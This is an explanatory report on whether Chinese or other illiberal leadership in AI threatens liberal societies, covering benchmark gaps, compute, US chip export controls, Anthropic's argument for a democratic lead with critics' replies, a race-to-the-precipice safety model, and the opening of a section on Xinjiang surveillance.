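# Risks to Liberal Societies from Chinese or Illiberal Leadership in AI

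## What AI leadership means and who holds it in late 2026

Liberal societies could suffer if China, or another government with weak checks on its power, controlled the most capable artificial intelligence systems or the supply of them. A liberal society has competitive elections, independent courts, free expression and legal limits on what the state may do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else in AI development. Because China is a one-party state, the race between them is political as well as commercial. People disagree about how much a lead would matter. The American developer Anthropic is among those who think it would matter a great deal.

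A country can lead in AI in several ways. It leads in capability if its developers have the models that do the hardest tasks best, in adoption at home if its factories, hospitals and offices use AI more than those elsewhere, and in supply abroad if the rest of the world relies on its models, chips or data centres. A country can lead in one of these ways without leading in the others. For example, the country with the best models can keep them to itself or charge more than most of the world will pay, and a country with second-best models can become the world's main supplier by giving them away.

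### Models, compute and distillation

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so models soon lose the label. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Customers use it over the internet, and the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and alter the model and keep running it whatever the developer later decides. Most top American models are closed and many top Chinese ones are open-weight, as Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House of Representatives committee in April.

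Compute is computing power, mainly from specialised chips. Developers need it to train a model and to run it for users (inference). American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful AI chips. Since October 2022, US export controls have required sellers to get a government licence before sending these chips to China.

Chinese developers, short of compute, have relied on methods that need less of it. One is distillation, in which a laboratory sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models. Chan thinks these campaigns are serious, but that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories' published research contains real innovations, which American researchers recognise. If Chan is right, preventing distillation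 would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

### The gap in capability

The United States leads in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and American models held the top spot from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The lag between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match it averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

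The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old, and therefore lagged the frontier by about that long.

CAISI scores models using item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model one ability score. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek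 V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Confidence in the eight-month estimate depends on which tests one thinks should count. DeepSeek's own technical report puts V4 roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which would make the lag about two months. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and that some are not public, which makes it hard for a developer to train for them. This is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it does less to address concerns about weighting. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, but it tested DeepSeek V4 on only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, and it had to infer the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders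 cannot rerun the non-public tests, and CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competing countries. These limitations don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they are a reason to treat "about eight months" as the result of one of several defensible sets of choices.

CAISI's next assessment gave a somewhat shorter lag. The Beijing firm Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that date. Overall it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and in cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6 of February 2026, which implies lags of about six and four months. Z.ai had claimed more, placing its model between Anthropic's later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. A selection of CAISI's scores, in percent, shows where such claims hold up and where they fail:

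| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to public software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (inferred) | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language; not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 |

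The Chinese models are nearly level in mathematics and science but far behind on the last two rows. At least part of the reason must be that the mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate strong models. Developers may also have tuned the Chinese models to well-known tests, but that alone would not explain the difference, because CTF-Archive is public too and the gap there is wide.

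On 16 July, Moonshot AI, also of Beijing, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites) on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between rival answers. In Arena's wider text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less.

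The headline went further than the evidence. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the frontier in the one field that the British and American institutes had tested. On 41 tasks that required attacking the software engine inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the uneven performance. The two results are compatible because a vote on which web page looks better does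 not measure skill at long technical tasks.

American models still led in November 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China lags by about six and a half months, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models of any nationality have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A reasonable range for the Chinese lag is therefore four to eight months, though the gap is smaller on some popular tasks and larger on the hardest ones.

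### The gap in compute

Compute is much more lopsided. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 and drew 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. Its computing capacity was 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

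Huawei does not publish these figures, so Epoch inferred them. It measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much power the site could use from how much heat that equipment could remove, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch checked the result against the capacity of the site's electrical substation and backup generators. The article also explains that China is held back by its chips rather than its electricity supply. Nvidia's latest chips do about two and a half times as much work per unit of power as Huawei's, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would deliver about 40 percent of the computing. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also have grown by then.

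National figures, which are better evidence than a single pair of sites, also show a large American lead in compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, which also counts foreign cloud servers that Chinese firms rent, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and that the United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training. The totals for China are uncertain because a good part of its stock was smuggled in. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

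Chan attributes the short American lead, only some months despite a large advantage in compute, to more efficient Chinese model designs, smuggled chips, servers rented overseas and distillation. On this view, the lead could lengthen if American enforcement closed some of those channels, or shrink if Chinese chips improved. Those chips are improving, but the near-term plans for them have more to do with serving users than with building better models. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training.

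### Use at home and supply abroad

These figures are less discouraging for the Chinese government if, as Chan argues, it aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and public services rather than only to have the best model. Chan also argues that Chinese industry is especially keen on machines that act in the physical world. The Chinese robot maker Unitree, for example, announced that it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how using AI in industry could give China an advantage that chip controls do not affect. Factories that use AI generate production data, the data improve industrial AI, and factories then use it more. Open-weight models need less compute to deploy well, so the cycle depends less and less on advanced chips.

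This argument concerns where China is heading and doesn't measure who uses more AI today. The evidence is mixed even in physical AI. Chan notes that the industry widely regards two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, as the leaders in self-driving technology. A Chinese lead in domestic adoption is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for an American lead in capability.

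Whether the United States or China leads in supplying AI abroad depends on the measure. American firms are far ahead in revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But China leads in downloads, since its open-weight models have overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Revenue pays for the next generation of models, but a government worried about foreign influence might reasonably care more about downloads, because they affect whose models are built into other people's software.

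### Liberal, illiberal and autocratic states

This report also concerns the kind of state that leads. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, offers the most detailed definitions. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines an electoral democracy as a state with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can compete freely, and enough freedom of speech, media and association for them to compete on reasonably equal terms. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects civil liberties equally. An autocracy does not meet the standard for an electoral democracy. Some autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair, while closed autocracies, including China, do not let parties compete for national power.

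Illiberal democracy is a looser term for a state that holds contested elections while its government weakens courts, media or minority rights. Neither V-Dem nor the American organisation Freedom House uses it as a category. The usual example is Hungary under the Fidesz party. Freedom House's *Hungary* reports that the Fidesz government passed laws that hampered opposition groups, journalists, universities and civic organisations critical of it. Freedom House rates the country Partly Free, with a score of 65 out of 100.

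Both organisations rely on expert judgement. V-Dem typically has five or more specialists on a country rate each indicator independently, then uses a statistical model to combine their answers into indices from 0 to 1 with a margin of uncertainty. For Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), analysts gave each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. Advisers and staff then reviewed the scores, and the totals determined whether a country was rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

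V-Dem and Freedom House disagreed about the United States in 2026. V-Dem lowered the country's liberal democracy score from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, and Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy. Freedom House lowered its score by 3 points, to 81 out of 100, and still rates the country Free. The two assessments differ less than the labels suggest, since both recorded an unusually sharp American decline. V-Dem's liberal index gives great weight to checks on the executive, where its experts saw much of the damage, and Freedom House's top category is broad, with 88 countries.

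There is also a dispute within V-Dem. Nord and colleagues report that democracy for the average person worldwide has fallen back to its 1978 level. The project's steering committee, using the same data, observes that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both statements can be true because Nord and colleagues weight countries by population, and several very populous countries have become less democratic.

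The American rating matters more for the politics of AI than these global averages. V-Dem rates the United States, the leader in AI capability, as an electoral democracy whose liberal safeguards have weakened. AI competition can therefore no longer be described without qualification as a contest between a liberal leader and an autocratic challenger, and concern about illiberal leadership has to extend beyond China.

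### How another state's lead could reach a liberal society

A foreign lead in AI can change people's lives at home through dependence, norms or unequal access, but it does not change them by itself.

A country depends on whoever supplies its AI. That dependence becomes strategic when a foreign supplier is hard to replace and the supplier's government can use that as leverage. For example, a country whose tax office had built its work around a foreign closed model might have to make concessions in an unrelated trade dispute to keep access to the model.

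Norms for AI use are the shared expectations, standards and laws about how people, and especially governments, may use AI. A country that supplies much of the world's AI, or uses it widely at home, strongly influences what people elsewhere consider normal. For example, a city might buy a foreign policing system that identifies every face in a crowd by default, and within a few years its residents might stop thinking of this as a choice.

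A lead in capability creates unequal access to the best models, which would matter even to a country that bought nothing from the leader and ignored its standards. If one state's agencies had a model that could find flaws in common software months before anyone else's, they could break into foreign networks before the defenders knew the flaws existed.

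## Anthropic's argument that democracies must lead, and the replies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, has published the fullest statement of the worry about Chinese leadership in AI. Its paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible worlds in that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese systems run a growing part of the world economy, and the Chinese Communist Party automates repression. Anthropic thinks that policy choices made in 2026, mostly about chips, will determine which of these happens.

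Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already set out this plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that AI would not automatically favour democracy, because it would help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. The 2028 paper keeps this plan and bases it on a further claim about the people who carry out repression.

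Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It wants government help in selling American AI abroad, legal measures against distillation, and tighter controls on the chips that Chinese laboratories buy, smuggle or rent. The last two would weaken competitors that undercut its prices. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has the opposite interest. But Anthropic's interest is a reason for caution about claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation.

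The argument has six premises, and they do not stand or fall together.

### Premise 1: the builder's political system shapes the rules

Anthropic holds that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that those rules will help determine whose interests it serves. This could happen in two ways. A government has legal power over developers on its territory, so it can require them to censor their products or forbid it. Customers abroad also tend to keep a product's default settings.

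Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, replied two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding thinks the premise repeats, in reverse, the mistake many Americans made when they expected the internet to spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see no more reason to expect Chinese-style infrastructure to increase repression by governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. Ding also doubts that any system is all-American or all-Chinese. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove the censorship.

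The Perplexity case shows that a company can remove a foreign government's rules from a model if it has the weights and wants to. It doesn't show that most companies will do so, and users of a closed model can't. Yoo and Mueller also leave out the governments that matter most here, those partway to authoritarianism, for which a cheap surveillance system might make a difference.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, gives a different reason for doubt in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He expects American firms to stay ahead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. If leadership divides this way, no single country sets the rules. Anthropic partly agrees, since it describes a contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability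 through the economic upheaval. They disagree over whether capability drives the other three. China gained its lead in downloads with models some months behind the best, which supports Kahl's view.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic's argument refers to "democracies", but in its good scenario every frontier laboratory is American, so the rules would mostly be American. If Anthropic is right that democracies must lead, the recent weakening of checks on the American executive should worry people in other countries too.

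### Premise 2: AI removes a ruler's need for human enforcers

Dictators rely on police officers, soldiers, censors and informers to read letters, follow suspects and clear protesters from squares. This dependence has limited repression in two ways. First, watching a person takes hours of work, so a state barely watches most people. Second, enforcers sometimes refuse orders because of their conscience or because they have relatives in the crowd. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days. A ruler who fears such a refusal has to avoid giving orders that might provoke it.

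Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this dependence. Once a model can read every message, monitoring one more person takes almost no extra effort. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a government that controls the training can remove those refusals.

The claim that repression could become permanent follows from the point about loyalty. Autocracies have often ended when enough of their defenders stopped obeying. If machines enforced a regime's orders, almost everyone in the country could oppose it and still be unable to remove it. The next ruler would also inherit the machines intact, so the regime could survive a leader's death.

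How far AI has replaced human enforcers depends on the task. Enforcement involves watching people, judging who is a threat, and using force. Anthropic's main evidence, the facial recognition and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, concerns the watching and some of the judging. Arresting and guarding people still requires human enforcers, so for now AI only reduces the number a ruler needs. Even that may be dangerous, because a small, well-paid force is easier to keep loyal than a large one. But whoever ran the machines would have great power over the ruler, and coups and succession fights have ended many autocracies that faced no threat from mass protest. The premise therefore supports the claim that AI could close one important way out of autocracy, but it does not establish that AI would close all of them.

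A bigger problem for Anthropic is that this premise is about how capable AI becomes, not who gets there first. If a model of a certain strength can automate a secret police, an American lead of one or two years delays automated repression in China by that long. The conclusion that democracies must lead therefore depends on their using that time to achieve something lasting. Anthropic says a lead would help democracies obtain favourable terms from authoritarian states and make it harder for those states to use AI against civil liberties. It does not explain what terms would stop a government from using AI on its own citizens, the use autocrats would presumably be least willing to give up.

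The reasoning also applies outside China. An elected president who could police a city with machines would depend less on officers who might refuse an illegal order.

### Premise 3: new capabilities reach the military within weeks

Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new capability, such as targeting or steering drone swarms, the government that controls the model can field that capability in "weeks, not years". If so, a lead of a few months could change the military balance. Anthropic's best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

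Ding grants that this last point has some merit. Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to share what such a model finds with the government, though it is unclear who must report what. But Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

Ding thinks Anthropic is badly wrong about how quickly AI will change armed forces in general. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are those, like electricity, that eventually change most of the economy, and finds that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Organisations have to change before they can use a new technology well. Ding gives the small example of an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers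 built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redefine their jobs. An army would have to make similar adjustments across its whole structure.

Recent wars offer some support for both views. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran on software from the American firm Palantir and on Claude. In February 2026 the system helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. In earlier testing, a cell of 20 people using it matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that the United States had used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These large effects did not take decades to achieve. But the Pentagon had begun Project Maven in 2017, so the new models were added to software,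 data links and staff routines that had taken years to build. A military may be able to put a better model into such a system within weeks, but creating the system takes much longer. How quickly China could put a better model to military use therefore depends a good deal on what its military has already built.

In Anthropic's bad scenario, China makes up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster. Ding replies that China has usually been slow to spread new technology. It has strong cloud-computing companies, for example, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. Ding also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry. This evidence is about earlier technologies, but because of it, anyone who expects AI to be different has the burden of proof.

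One of Ding's readers, who admires the book, complained in a comment beneath the article that Ding hardly considers the prospect of AI improving massively and quickly, in particular by speeding up AI research itself. The objection is serious because a capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help a factory owner redesign the factory, and so do much of the reorganising that has slowed the adoption of every earlier technology. Ding does mention the possibility, but an experiment by three engineers with early tools is weak evidence about what later systems will be able to do.

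Ding also mocks Anthropic's dates. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI, meaning AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, in 2026 or 2027, and now the company writes about 2028. Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast, so the charge is weaker than it looks. But Ding is right that the date matters to policy. The benefits of chip controls come early, while China is short of chips, and the drawbacks come later, once China has built an industry that no longer needs American chips. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks matter much more.

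### Premise 4: a close race weakens safety

Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. In its view, a comfortable lead would give the leader time to be careful. Anthropic also says that Chinese safety practices are already worse, and that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations.

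*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this reasoning precise with a well-known model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. The equations below follow the restatement in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021).

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, where s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning without one is worth 1, so the winner's expected payoff is s. A loser's expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where s is the winner's level of safety and e, the enmity between the teams, also runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

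Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore win with a safety level of at most Δ/e. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

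With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, for example, the leader's safety is 0.25. If it tried 0.5 instead, the follower could win with safety of just under 0.3, which is worth far more to it than the 0.1 it would expect from losing. Some other combinations:

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety (Δ/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
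| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Doubling the gap makes the race safer, as Anthropic would expect, but halving the enmity makes it just as much safer. The last two rows show why this matters for chip controls. If a policy widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster goes up slightly.

Ding cites the same model as a reason to doubt that a large American lead is safer, but the cited passage is about the effect of adding teams when each team knows only its own capability. Anthropic's claim is about the size of the lead, and the model's results support that claim. Ding argues more convincingly that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation with China on safety, which would be particularly harmful if chips turned out to be useful for verifying an agreement.

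Others think racing defeats its own purpose. People who favour a race tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing also raises risks for the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race, so it isn't in a state's own interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. Anthropic, by contrast, supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. A Chinese government in a weak position might make concessions, or it might refuse to negotiate until it had caught up, and neither side has much evidence about which is more likely.

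The model is too simple to settle the matter because it describes a single contest with one winner, while Anthropic says the competition has no finish line. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a continuing competition between two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. It finds that the firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold to a slower pace. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, teams that know more about each other run greater risks. The results may differ because firms in a continuing competition can respond to what they see. Nobody knows how to turn a six-month lead into a value of Δ, so the formula explains why a narrow gap could be dangerous but doesn't show how dangerous the present one is.

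### Premise 5: compute decides the outcome

Anthropic accepts that talent, data and algorithms matter, but considers them useless without enough chips. It also expects an advantage in compute to grow, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, having more chips will in effect mean having more researchers. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that if no American chips reached China, by sale or by smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. If Nvidia could sell China unlimited numbers of its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

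The American lead in models is short, which is the obvious difficulty for this argument. Anthropic attributes the short lead to smuggled chips, rented servers and distillation, three of the four causes Chan gives. If Chinese laboratories kept pace after the United States closed those channels, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

Ding warns that controls may also push China to develop its own advanced chips sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. The Institute for Progress argues more convincingly that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet domestic demand, so American sales would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese production. That argument holds as long as factory capacity limits China's supply.

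### The American controls and the rule of 16 November 2026

American policy has followed Anthropic's advice only in part, and inconsistently. In November 2023, about a year after the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require licences for chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration never enforced. Policy then loosened in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against licences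 for chips of that class with case-by-case review (BIS, 2026).

Chinese companies could rent computing time abroad throughout this period. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it did not expressly cover a data centre in another country that sold computing time to that entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026 rented servers abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

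On 16 November BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already provides this much has 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Unless the buyer is American, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

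"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of "aggregate TPP", at one data centre or across several linked ones, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out. TPP, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication stops a chip from looking more powerful merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. The reference page *peak FLOPS* gives the H100's top speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

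TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,830

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

ChinaTalk estimates about 760, and The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. This limit is low, at less than one percent of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, so the rule will cover many data centres that only run models for users as well as those that train them.

The exceptions may matter more than the threshold. The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products. Johor is the Malaysian centre of this trade, and the company that runs its two largest sites earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If ByteDance can label its use of rented chips as recommender systems, the rule loses much of its effect. The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United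 States, so a Chinese firm could rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such services. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered them all along, which would make years of ordinary business retroactively unlawful.

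### Premise 6: a lead of 12 to 24 months can be secured

The remote-access rule is the closest thing yet to a trial of Anthropic's programme. ChinaTalk's estimates roughly imply that for every ten percentage points of China's rented compute the rule stops, China's compute for frontier work falls behind by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in ChinaTalk's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat over half of the rented compute. If all six months carried over into the quality of models, today's gap of four to eight months would become ten to fourteen, which only just reaches Anthropic's range. Less would carry over in practice, because a follower can copy and distil. A lead of 12 months looks possible if the United States also suppresses smuggling and distillation, but a lead of 24 months would need much more than any measure adopted so far.

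Some critics doubt that such a lead would have the effects that Anthropic expects. Ding objects to being offered only two futures and thinks others are more likely. In one possible future between the two, American models are a little ahead, Chinese models are widely used abroad, and repression grows in some countries but not in others. Kahl's forecast of an "asymmetric" division between two AI powers is a version of this. Kahl judged in January 2026 that the best American models were already only marginally better than the best Chinese ones for many practical tasks, such as summarising documents or writing routine code. More capable models will matter most for harder work, including research and hacking, so whether Kahl's point continues to hold depends on how much economies and armies come to rely on such work.

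Späth subtitles his analysis "The Race That Isn't One", but he agrees with Anthropic that the United States and China are in a race. He writes that their contest is first-past-the-post, and that having the best models, the most compute and the most talent largely decides it. He objects that other states are in a different contest and should stop behaving as if they could win this one. Almost none of them can control every layer of the technology, from chips to models. They can choose whom to depend on and on what terms, and they can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, because openly available models keep catching up with the best within months.

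This complicates Anthropic's case as it applies to liberal societies outside the United States. Anthropic wants to stop Chinese developers from catching up, but their progress also gives countries such as Germany and Brazil an alternative to closed American models. If Anthropic's programme succeeded, these countries would have less to fear from a Chinese supplier but would depend more on a few American companies and on the US government, which can give those companies orders.

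## AI surveillance in Xinjiang and its sale abroad

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and its police seem to have taken computerised surveillance further than any other force in the country. Their main system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, pools data about residents and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* gives the fullest account of how it works. The organisation obtained a copy of the platform's phone app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, examined the code to learn what officers were asked to do. Neither logged in to the central system. The app dates from November 2017, so the report describes the platform during the mass detentions, when, by credible estimates, up to a million people were held in the region's "political education"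 camps.

### From data to detention

The platform combines records that separate offices would normally hold. It receives footage from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and records of who has passed through checkpoints and gated housing estates. "Wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also draws on data about electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol purchases, for which drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card since July 2016. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's height, blood type, religious practice and contacts abroad. All this information is linked to one person through the national identity number that every Chinese citizen has.

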